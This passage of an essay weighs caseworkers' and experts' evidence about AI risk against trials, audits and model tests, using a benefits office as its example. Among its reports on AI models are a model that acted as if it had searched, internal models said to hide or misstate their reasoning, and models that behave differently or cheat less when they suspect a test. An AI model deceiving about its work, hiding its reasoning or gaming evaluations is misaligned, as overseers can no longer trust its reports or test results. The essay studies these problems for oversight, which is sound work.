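Much of what caseworkers know will still be useful. A model update doesn't change how a backlog leads people to skip checks, which documents arrive crumpled, or how a month without rent money affects a family. The types of AI failure also seem to change less between models than their rates do. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models, and the rates of eleven changed by a factor of more than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But they knew of only one significant new kind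 of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT across the four releases they studied. It appeared with GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched.

The office should therefore test for old failures again, without assuming that they still happen at the old rate. Caseworker A kept copies of the three letters with skipped pages. The engineer can run them through every new version in a few minutes, along with a sample of letters that the old version handled correctly, to check for negative flips.

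### Reasoning about events nobody has seen

Practitioners can sometimes predict a failure without having seen it, as the engineer did with the shared folder. Kahneman and Klein explain that experienced fire commanders have seen many fires and probably imagined many more. They think of a plan, imagine carrying it out, and change it if they see that it wouldn't work. In Klein's premortem method, members of a project team similarly imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down the reasons. People tend to think of more criticisms when someone tells them the failure is certain.

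This is a good reply to anyone who would limit practitioners to reporting what they have witnessed. But the mechanism has to work the way the practitioner thinks it does where they apply it. The scientists who misjudged Cumbria's grass reasoned from the wrong kind of soil. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where something had unexpectedly damaged the heat shielding around the structural supports. Fighting fires in other buildings had given them no chance to learn what would happen.

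Practitioners can usually reason more reliably about the ordinary software around an AI model than about the model itself. The engineer can read the rule that searches by surname and work out when it will fail. Nobody at the office can work out in the same way when the model will misread a letter, so people tend to guess from what they have seen it do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks. People guessed in consistent ways, but when mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people chose to give them. Someone who sees a model answer a hard question may trust it with an easy one that it gets wrong.

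One problem used by Kim and colleagues shows how odd these failures can be. A juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The juggler therefore has 24 blue golf balls, but one model repeatedly gave other answers, such as 12. It rarely failed when the problem used a different fraction. Knowing how people learn arithmetic would not have helped anyone predict this.

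A prediction from a mechanism also needs a test that could prove it wrong. The engineer can make up 30 letters for pairs of claimants who share a surname and a building. If the assistant confuses such pairs one time in ten, the test has about a 96% chance of exposing the problem, whereas six months of ordinary letters had an 11% chance. Kim and colleagues used the same principle to estimate failure rates. By concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause failures, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing. If the assistant makes no mistakes in the 30 letters, its failure rate for such pairs could still be as high as 1 in 10 by the rule of three, and the engineer would need about 300 letters without a mistake to lower that bound to 1 in 100.

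## Who takes part, and what may they leave unsaid?

Five caseworkers and the engineer attended the benefits office's session on 26 October, and the other seven caseworkers sent notes. Nobody who scans documents took part, although scanning is the first step on the office's map. Suppose a contractor's clerks scan the post at night and know that damp paper makes the scanner pull two sheets through at once. That could explain some of the skipped pages, while the engineer looks for the fault in the assistant. The manager excluded the clerks unintentionally, by inviting only the office's own staff to a daytime meeting.

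Asking for volunteers can distort the results in either direction. Suppose 100 people use an AI tool and 20 of them (20%) have had a serious problem with it. If half of those 20 volunteer but only a tenth of the others do, 10 of the 18 volunteers, or 56%, report a serious problem. If the session attracts enthusiasts instead, perhaps one of the 20 and a quarter of the others volunteer, and the figure is 5%. Both groups still include someone who can describe the problem, so who volunteers affects estimates of how often a failure happens more than evidence that it can happen. The exception is a failure that only the absent people see, like the clerks' damp paper.

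People's interests also affect what they notice. A caseworker who helped choose the assistant may dismiss its errors as early problems, while one who expects to lose a job to it may remember every error and call each one typical. Those with the worst experiences may already have left. A workshop for current staff at a transport startup would not have included the policy analyst who quit over forged documents.

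The manager can list everyone who handles a letter, note which groups attended, and call a former employee or visit the clerks at the start of their shift. If nobody who works on a step took part, the manager should record that in the log, because a short list of risks for that step may only mean that the office didn't ask the right people.

### How IBM developers ranked risks

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents for uses such as customer support and banking. Before the interview, the researchers gave each developer a list of principles, including privacy and fairness, and asked which three concerned them most for their product. The developers then rated how relevant various related risks were. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random and asked each developer to rank them by importance and explain the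 order.

The study shows what developers considered when they ranked risks, but not which risk ranked highest overall, because each developer ranked a different five.

| Consideration | Developers who raised it |
|---|---|
| How well the agent does its task | 14 |
| Confidence in the model, tools and other parts of the system | 14 |
| Whether people will adopt the product | 13 |
| How serious a failure would be after release | 12 |
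| Legal or financial consequences of breaking regulations | 11 |
| Clients' concerns and current business priorities | 9 |
| How hard the risk is to fix | 9 |

One developer gave a low rank to the risk that attackers would exploit users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". Another ranked leaks of proprietary data highly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. These rankings therefore don't measure severity alone. A low rank could mean that a risk was minor, already dealt with by the team, easy to fix, or not due for attention until next year.

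Fifteen of the 35 described risks as partly or wholly someone else's responsibility, often because another team had built the component. One said, "I'm the tech guy," and called regulatory matters "not really my concern". Another developer's agent relied on a tool with a security weakness, but the team that owned the tool didn't consider fixing it a priority. A workshop attended only by developers like these could leave out a risk they all knew about, because each assumed another department would list it. When someone at the benefits office says a risk belongs to another team, the facilitator should ask which team and invite one of its members.

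Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses and threats to users' privacy. They contrast this with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the main concerns about AI. The contrast is weaker than it looks, partly because fourteen developers did worry that agents would leak confidential or personal information, though mostly from company files and customer data. Also, developers could rank job losses only if they had chosen the principle about human, social and environmental wellbeing and rated the risk as relevant, and the random draw had then picked it. The study is better evidence that developers seldom bring up job losses unprompted than that they consider them unimportant.

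All 35 interviewees had already worked on reducing risks, at a company with an AI ethics board, so they were probably more aware of risks than most developers. The interviewer also worked for IBM at the time, which may have made some people cautious, although one developer called the disclaimer their own team used as a safeguard "a crappy solution".

### Getting candid accounts on the record

Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, studied how people involved in developing AI deal with risk in their daily work. They found that practitioners often talk candidly about risk but rarely agree to do so on the record. Many of their partners in a larger research project declined. A medical device company agreed, but the researchers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get the company's approval before using reports of the discussions.

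The researchers spoke to five people for about five hours in total: three staff from the device company, a cybersecurity expert who worked on cars, and someone who had worked for Britain's medical devices regulator. The cybersecurity expert described a braking system with around 20 sensors, all of which used machine learning. The safety engineers who had to approve it had said in interviews that there was no machine learning on the vehicle. The researchers take this to mean that the engineers didn't know, which may be right. But the expert also mentioned that whoever signed off on the system could end up in court after an accident, so an engineer would have had a reason not to acknowledge the machine learning.

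Crabtree and colleagues defend their small sample by arguing that qualitative research is valuable for its insights rather than its numbers. That defence is fair for the braking example, which identifies a problem that other carmakers can look for. It doesn't help readers estimate how often people stay silent, because the researchers don't report how many partners they asked or how many refused. The device company's approval also limits what readers can conclude. If the paper doesn't mention a problem with the company's products, the staff may not have known about it, they may have kept quiet, or the company may not have let the researchers publish it.

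### Waiting, deference and early agreement

Even people who are willing to talk may not get the chance. If six people share an hour equally, each speaks for ten minutes and listens for 50, often while trying to remember a point. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), the psychologists Diehl and Stroebe tested the effect of this waiting by putting people in separate rooms and letting some speak only when nobody else in their group was speaking. These people produced far fewer ideas than those who could speak at any time, even when they couldn't hear the others. The task was to think of ideas rather than remember failures, but a caseworker waiting to describe a strange letter could similarly forget what they meant to say.

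Deference is a different problem, because the person remembers the risk but decides not to mention it. Caseworker D might not have admitted to approving drafts without reading them if the manager had been in the room. Even without a threat, D might have kept quiet because the manager chose the assistant or writes D's annual review.

Early agreement can make one opinion look like several. If a senior caseworker praises the assistant and a colleague then decides not to mention one letter they had doubts about, the recorder may write that everyone was satisfied. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several others give an obviously wrong answer. They gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately.

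Both sets of experiments support having people write notes before the discussion, as the benefits office did. If D's note might be awkward for D, the facilitator can collect the notes and read them out without names. This won't always hide who wrote them, because everyone in an office of twelve caseworkers may know who handled the claimant with two tenancies.

The office can also hold separate sessions for caseworkers and managers. In Cooper's construction survey, site workers rated risks higher than their managers did, and a mixed meeting could easily have hidden that difference. This evidence is indirect, since it doesn't show that separate meetings produce better lists. Managers sometimes know useful things, such as that a safeguard has changed, so the facilitator should combine the lists afterwards.

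### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, then set up a national reporting scheme. Pilots had reason not to confess mistakes to the organisation that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports.

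The Aviation Safety Reporting System is confidential rather than anonymous. Reporters give their names, so NASA's analysts can call them with questions. The analysts remove identifying details before they add the report to a public database. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

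The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes when doing so is safe and useful to them. That count doesn't show what share of mistakes they report, and NASA warns that the database can't show how common a problem is. Protection also affects which events people report, since a pilot who has broken a rule has more to gain from reporting than one who has only noticed a confusing chart.

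For the benefits office, the closest equivalent would be someone outside the managers' chain of command who takes reports, asks follow-up questions and passes on the facts without the reporter's name. An anonymous box would be easier to set up, but if someone wrote only "wrong income again", nobody could ask them which letter they meant.

### What AI company staff can tell outsiders

Staff at the leading AI companies have seen models that outsiders can't test. In November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), was based on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible,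 to control in internal tests, and that some appeared to hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it. Some insiders thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that staff have these doubts.

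The report is strong evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies. It is much weaker evidence of how many employees share them, because readers don't know how many people Mills approached or how the sources came to talk to a journalist. Some sources may also have heard about the same test from the same colleague, in which case their accounts aren't independent. A source who watched a model get around a restriction can report that as an observation, but "this model can never be safely released" is a prediction about safeguards that nobody has built yet.

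The same caution applies when staff are reassuring. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of AI that automates AI research relied partly on an internal survey of staff about how they used the company's models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

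### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can't settle such questions by reading the evidence, because much of it is confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company has therefore given a METR team access similar to employees', so that METR can examine the evidence and publish its conclusions. Staff can then, without leaking anything, explain a concern to someone who can check it.

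According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews with staff, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. Interviews alone can mislead because of who is chosen and what they remember, but METR could compare the staff's answers with the data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

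Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

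An assessor with this access can publicly disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. We can't tell from the review whether the staff who spoke to Axios in November were right, since they may have had newer models in mind.

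OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will work inside the company for four months. Under terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

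This rule helps keep rumours out of the published findings. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the system for monitoring AI agents failed for a weekend. Apollo can look for a gap in the logs and publish the finding if it sees one. But if the engineer says that a manager dismissed a warning in conversation, there may be no log to check, and publication would depend on the manager's company.

In a six-week pilot, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access isn't comparable to an employee's, that OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and that Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company, which are the models that worried Axios's sources. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's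 board, so if the pilot confirmed the sources' fears about an internal model, Transluce could tell the committee but not the public.

### Fear and exaggeration in the record

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the company's statements had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI said they had committed a serious breach of trust and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith. Employees who can't tell which account is right may still decide it is safer to say less.

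People who are afraid to report a problem mostly leave it out of the record. Suppose the case-file system at the benefits office shows that caseworkers approved 400 drafts in a month without opening the original letters. They admit to 30 of these in signed notes and 250 in confidential ones. The difference suggests that people are afraid or embarrassed to sign, and the remaining 150 may be cases they forgot or still don't want to mention. Without the system's count, 30 admissions would look like a minor problem. Fear may also show up as vague wording, as complaints that arrive only after someone has resigned, or as a sudden drop in reports after a dismissal while the failures continue.

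Exaggeration produces claims that fail when someone checks them. Suppose the caseworkers usually report five serious errors a month, and a reviewer who doesn't know who reported them confirms three. Then the office announces that the assistant may replace some staff. The next month, the caseworkers report 25 serious errors, and the reviewer confirms two. If the extra reports came only from people looking more carefully, the number of confirmed errors should have risen. The reports may still be honest, because worried people can mistake a minor error for a serious one. Self-interest can also lead people to understate problems. For example, a supervisor whose bonus depends on the assistant's success might keep describing wrong refusals as "formatting issues".

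At the AI companies, fear and exaggeration are harder to tell apart, because frightened employees and exaggerating ones may both speak anonymously and give few details. Employees who own shares could lose money if their company holds back a model, which makes their warnings somewhat more believable. But claiming that a model is too powerful to release can also make the company look more impressive, and safety staff may want more influence over its decisions. An embedded assessor could ask employees for specific incidents and look for them in the logs, then search the same logs for incidents nobody mentioned.

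## How much weight should practitioner evidence carry beside systematic evidence?

Caseworker A told the benefits office that the assistant had skipped a page in three of the 40 drafts A compared with the originals. If A adds that the assistant is too dangerous to use, colleagues can accept the three cases and still reject that conclusion. Medicine has long dealt with this difference between what practitioners observe and what they conclude, because doctors who write treatment guidelines often have to advise on questions that no trial has answered.

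### Expert evidence and expert opinion

Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, call an expert's observations "expert evidence" and the conclusions an expert draws from them "expert opinion". If a surgeon reports operating on 100 men with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, the report is evidence, but the surgeon's conclusion that the operation works is opinion. That conclusion can be false even if the report is true, because the men might have survived without surgery. The developers in METR's first trial similarly misjudged how much time AI saved them.

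Schünemann and colleagues want guideline panels to handle expert evidence much as they handle research. The panel first decides which important questions research can't answer. It then sends every expert the same written form before the meeting, combines the answers, judges how reliable they are and publishes them. One panel did this for catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare disease that causes blood clots in several organs at once. Experts wrote down how many patients they had seen and estimated how much various treatments had helped. The panel treated the combined answers like a case series, which describes a set of patients without a comparison group, and rated their certainty as "very low", the lowest rating on medicine's GRADE scale. It still used them, because doctors had to treat these patients and each would otherwise have relied on even fewer cases.

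The form also shows that evidence and opinion are hard to separate. The number of patients is an observation, but to estimate how much a treatment helped, a doctor has to imagine what would have happened without it. A form for the benefits office should therefore ask how many drafts a caseworker checked and how many were wrong, and leave out questions such as how much time the assistant saves.

Experts are often the best source of local facts. A World Health Organization panel had to recommend who should perform a freezing treatment for precancerous changes in the cervix, and it had evidence that nurses got better results than doctors. During the meeting, members raised a problem that a trial of the treatment would not have revealed. Junior doctors in some countries earned less than nurses, so a strong recommendation to use nurses could have left some poorer places with less treatment. Members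 shared what they knew about salaries so that the whole panel had the same information and could record its reasons.

Many guidelines don't record what their expert opinion is based on. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* examined 69 guidelines containing 2,390 recommendations, of which 907 were labeled "expert opinion". For 91% of these, the guideline gave no reason for using the label. When guidelines did mention evidence, it most often came from studies of a different question. So a doctor reading "expert opinion" can't tell whether the panel had seen hundreds of similar patients or was extrapolating from a trial of something else.

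Medicine has no universally accepted definition of expert opinion, according to Nagavci, Gáspár and Lakatos (2025) in *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines*. *The Semmelweis Framework* draws its definition from 98 organisations' manuals and includes clinical experience, judgement, indirect evidence and reasoning from mechanisms. At the benefits office, this definition would put A's three skipped pages under the same heading as the engineer's worry about the shared folder. The narrower definition, which separates them, is more useful for a risk log, because checking A's report means looking at the saved letters, while checking the engineer's worry requires a new test.

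Opinion is still necessary after it has been separated from evidence. In *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019) argue that calling some guidelines evidence-based and others consensus-based is misleading, since both require consensus. Even an excellent trial of chemotherapy can't determine whether living slightly longer is worth the side effects.

Schünemann and colleagues expect their approach to lead panels to give less weight to experts' accounts, and they recommend it only where research is missing or inadequate. They had tried the forms in just a few guidelines and called for others to evaluate them, so the forms are supported more by reasoning than by evidence that they improve recommendations.

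### How far three reports should change the manager's mind

A manager who sees a "very low" rating knows to be cautious but not how much to change a decision. Bayes' rule can help, because it gives the probability of a claim after new evidence arrives.

Suppose the manager suspects that the assistant misreads a handwritten 1 as a 7 in rent amounts, and puts the probability at 10%. The manager asks the twelve caseworkers separately whether they have seen this. If the fault is real, there is a 60% chance that three or more will report it. If it isn't, there is still a 5% chance, because people misread letters themselves or blame the assistant for a claimant's mistake. Three caseworkers report it. The probability that the fault is real is now:

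(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 57%

Of 1,000 suspicions like this one, the fault would be real in 100, and 60 of those would produce three or more reports. Of the 900 with no fault, 45 would produce three or more reports anyway. The manager is looking at one of these 105 cases with three or more reports, and the fault is real in 60 of them.

Now suppose that all twelve caseworkers had read the same news story about another city's tool confusing 1s and 7s. They might blame any odd rent figure on this fault, so the chance of three or more reports without a real fault could be 30% instead of 5%:

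(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.06 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 18%

The caseworkers may be just as sincere as before, but three reports are now only twice as likely with a real fault as without one, down from twelve times. The story might also make people better at spotting a real fault. Even if that raised the chance of three reports when the fault is real from 60% to 90%, the probability of a real fault given three reports would be only 25%.

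A lack of reports changes the probability less than reports do. If there had been no news story and fewer than three caseworkers had reported the fault, the probability would have fallen from 10% to about 4.5%. It would not have fallen further because, on these assumptions, there is a 40% chance that fewer than three caseworkers would report a real fault.

All these inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that the most important one is how often caseworkers report faults that don't exist. The manager should try to measure this, for example by including a few invented faults in the questionnaire and counting how many people say they have seen them.

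A good test would change the probability much more. Suppose the engineer tests the assistant on a set of handwritten letters, with a 95% chance of exposing a real fault and a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the manager starts at 57%, a positive result raises the probability to 98% and a negative one lowers it to 6%. Starting from 18%, the figures are 91% and 1%. The news story makes much less difference after the test than before it. When a test this good is available, the caseworkers' reports are mainly useful for helping the engineer choose what to test.

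### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Some questions can't be tested quickly, so an organisation has to combine people's estimates instead. Formal methods for doing this are called expert elicitation.

The best-known method is Delphi, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. As *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes it, experts receive the same briefing and independently write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high or low answers, and the experts revise their estimates, repeating the process until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior caseworker to disagree with a senior one. The method is slow. Three rounds typically take three or four months, and a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts and multiple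 years.

People can easily mistake the agreement at the end for more evidence. If twelve caseworkers start with estimated error rates between 1% and 20% and finish with estimates between 4% and 6%, they have learned from each other's reasons without checking any more letters.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi method. Participants look into the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. They then see and discuss everyone's answers before privately estimating again. The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, so participants don't have to agree. The discussion is mainly for finding misunderstandings, such as one caseworker counting missing attachments as skipped pages while another doesn't.

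Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate how much damage AI could add to cyberattacks. Experts don't estimate the yearly damage directly. They estimate four things that determine it:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Dividing the question into four parts lets an expert on ransom payments answer one and an expert on break-ins answer another, but it also lets errors multiply. If all four answers were double the true values, the total would be 16 times too high. The researchers use ranges and simulations to carry the uncertainty through to the total, but this helps only if the experts' ranges are wide enough. They don't claim that the method works for gradual, widespread harms such as disruption of the labour market.

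Roger Cooke's method weights experts by how well they do on test questions. The experts answer these questions, whose true answers the organiser knows, alongside the questions that matter. For each question, they give a middle estimate, a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is accurate, about one of 20 true answers should fall below the low value and about one above the high value, with the other 18 split evenly around the middle estimates. Experts score well if their results come close to this pattern and their ranges are narrow. Those who score badly get little or no weight.

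The benefits office could take its test questions from the case-file system, for example by asking how many of last week's 480 drafts the caseworkers approved without opening the original. Suppose A then estimates that 2% of letters contain a wrong amount and a colleague estimates 12%. Counting both equally gives 7%. If A did much better on the test questions and received 80% of the weight, the answer would be 4%. (Cooke's method combines whole ranges, but the principle is the same.)

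The test questions have to resemble the real ones. Caseworkers who can estimate how many letters went unopened last week may be bad at predicting how the assistant will handle next year's income limits. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend structured elicitation with calibration for advanced AI. But if a catastrophe has never happened, an organiser can only ask test questions about related events.

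### What 272 risk specialists expected

The panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used Delphi without such a test. The experts assessed 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

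The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments took no additional measures. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons development. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, that estimate fell to 12%, and the estimate for every risk was still at least 5%.

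Guideline writers would class these figures as expert opinion. The experts gave reasons, but nobody had observed such a catastrophe, and the researchers describe the numbers as a summary of beliefs rather than of real-world frequencies. They also point out that the participants were risk specialists with no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. In earlier research on long-range forecasts, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than proven forecasters did.

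The researchers found their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". This loose standard would allow 20% from the panel and 2% from a platform. The definition of catastrophe is also very broad. Two experts might both give a 15% chance, one because of expected financial losses from fraud and the other because of a weapon that kills a million people, and the average would hide this difference.

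Of the 272 experts on the panel, between 34 and 163 rated each risk, and 214 completed all three rounds. The percentages are less trustworthy than the experts' reasons, which can suggest scenarios to investigate. Still, it is useful to know what informed people worry about.

The benefits office should be particularly careful with the rankings. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth when the experts chose their top concerns, but twentieth by severity. That doesn't make D's unopened letters a minor problem, because the experts were considering harm to society as a whole. The manager is responsible for one office, where overreliance could easily be the most serious risk.

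### Language models as panel members

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace the experts. They had a model answer separately in each of five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. In the full Delphi version, a model also wrote the anonymous summary between rounds.

They first tested the panel on questions with known answers. They gave it most AI agents' scores on a published set of hacking tasks and asked it to predict the score of an agent they had left out. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both much weaker than the models available in late 2026, were wrong by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Simply predicting the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the panels' predictions became nearly useless, so their accuracy depended on being told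 what they were estimating.

The models were worse at estimating their own uncertainty. The true score fell within their plausible ranges 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks, and the researchers warn against treating these ranges as calibrated. The test was also more like filling a gap in a table than predicting harm from a new technology.

For questions without known answers, the researchers compared the models with human panels. In one study of how much AI would help people write malware, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one group of human experts by an average of 5 points, while that group differed from a second group of experts by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 therefore gave answers that a human panel might have given, but we don't know whether either was right. When asked how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 2050 under high warming, both models gave a middle estimate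 of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

Such panels are easy to rerun, which helps when a question is misunderstood. In a study of ransomware, the briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000. The question concerned only victims who paid, but four of the five roles in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The researchers found the misunderstanding by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. With human experts, they might have had to reconvene the panel.

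When one model plays five expert roles, its answers are not independent. In the ransomware study, answers from the same model in different roles differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round, while answers from two models in the same role differed by 4.8. After the models read a summary of that round, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5. A manager who counts five agreeing roles as five opinions makes the same mistake as one who treats the twelve caseworkers' views as independent when they had all read the same news story.

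Murray and colleagues also explore using language models where human experts are scarce. This is reasonable for estimating a specific quantity, as long as the model gets a good briefing and someone checks it against human experts first. Its estimates can't replace the caseworkers' observations, because the model has no information about the backlog or the crumpled letters unless someone provides it.

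### Weaknesses of trials, audits and model tests

Systematic evidence should carry more weight than practitioners' impressions when both address the same question about the same system. Often, though, the systematic evidence addresses a different question or system, or arrives too late.

Suppose the office wants to run a randomised trial to test whether using the assistant raises the share of wrong letters from 2% to 4%. The trial would need about 1,140 letters written with the assistant and 1,140 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 480 letters a week, this would take almost five weeks, and someone would have to check every letter. But the vendor replaced version 2.3 three weeks after the caseworkers started using it, so the trial would have mixed two versions. Caseworker A had already found the skipped pages by then. Still, no caseworker relying on memory could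 reliably notice a rise from 2% to 4%, so the trial would be worth running if the vendor agreed to postpone the update.

An audit can cover letters that nobody complained about. If an auditor compares 300 randomly chosen letters with the case files, the office gets an error rate that doesn't depend on which errors people happened to notice. But an auditor can find only errors that leave a trace in the files. If the scanner pulled two damp sheets through together, the file would lack the second page, and the letter would appear correct. The clerks who run the scanner would know to look for the paper original.

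Tests of AI models are usually quicker, but many measure something other than risk. Murray and colleagues explain that leading AI companies' safety frameworks set limits on what a model is capable of, not on how much harm it is likely to do. Touzet and colleagues treat test scores as one input to a risk estimate. The manager can learn from a high score for reading scanned text that the model can read a typical page, but not whether the office's software sends it every page or whether tired caseworkers check the result.

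A newer difficulty is that testers can't assume a model would behave the same way in ordinary use, because it may act differently if it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often state that they are in a test, guess its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

The direction of the error isn't obvious either. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that models may do badly in tests because they misjudge what the tests measure. The finding favours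 OpenAI, which published it, and outsiders can't easily check it because they lack the company's records of real use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the OpenAI finding, because the line revealed what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

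A test can make a model look better or worse than it is in use, so someone has to compare the results with what happens at work. System logs are best for this, and practitioners can help identify which situations in the logs correspond to the test. But monitoring may become harder, because several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by Britain's AI Security Institute. If the assistant reads every page in the vendor's test but skips pages at the office, the caseworkers' saved letters should count for more than the test score, because they come from the conditions the manager cares about.

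### What the EU code and the NIST framework ask for

Official guidance allows for input from practitioners but doesn't specify how much weight to give it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists expert panels, interviews and surveys as ways companies can gather information about a risk. Its safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, so it would apply to the company that made the model behind the assistant, not to the benefits office.

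According to Jackson and colleagues, the code calls for these providers to estimate and model serious risks with "state of the art" methods, without defining what those are. Mengesha and colleagues find that it also requires companies to monitor models after release by collecting and analysing relevant data from inside and outside the company, but doesn't specify how to analyse it. A company could therefore survey its engineers and average their answers, or test their accuracy with Cooke's method first, and neither approach would clearly fit the code better.

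The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It recommends consulting users, outside specialists and affected communities when assessing a system, and asking people who know the field whether measurements taken in use show that the system is working as intended. This suits the benefits office, where caseworkers can tell the manager that an error rate looks low only because someone retypes the scrambled bank statements. But the framework has no formula for what to do when the caseworkers and the measurements disagree.

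### Matching the evidence to the decision

The manager can decide how much evidence to demand by comparing the cost of acting with the cost of failing to act. If acting would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when:

probability of the fault > cost of acting ÷ loss if the fault is real and nobody acts

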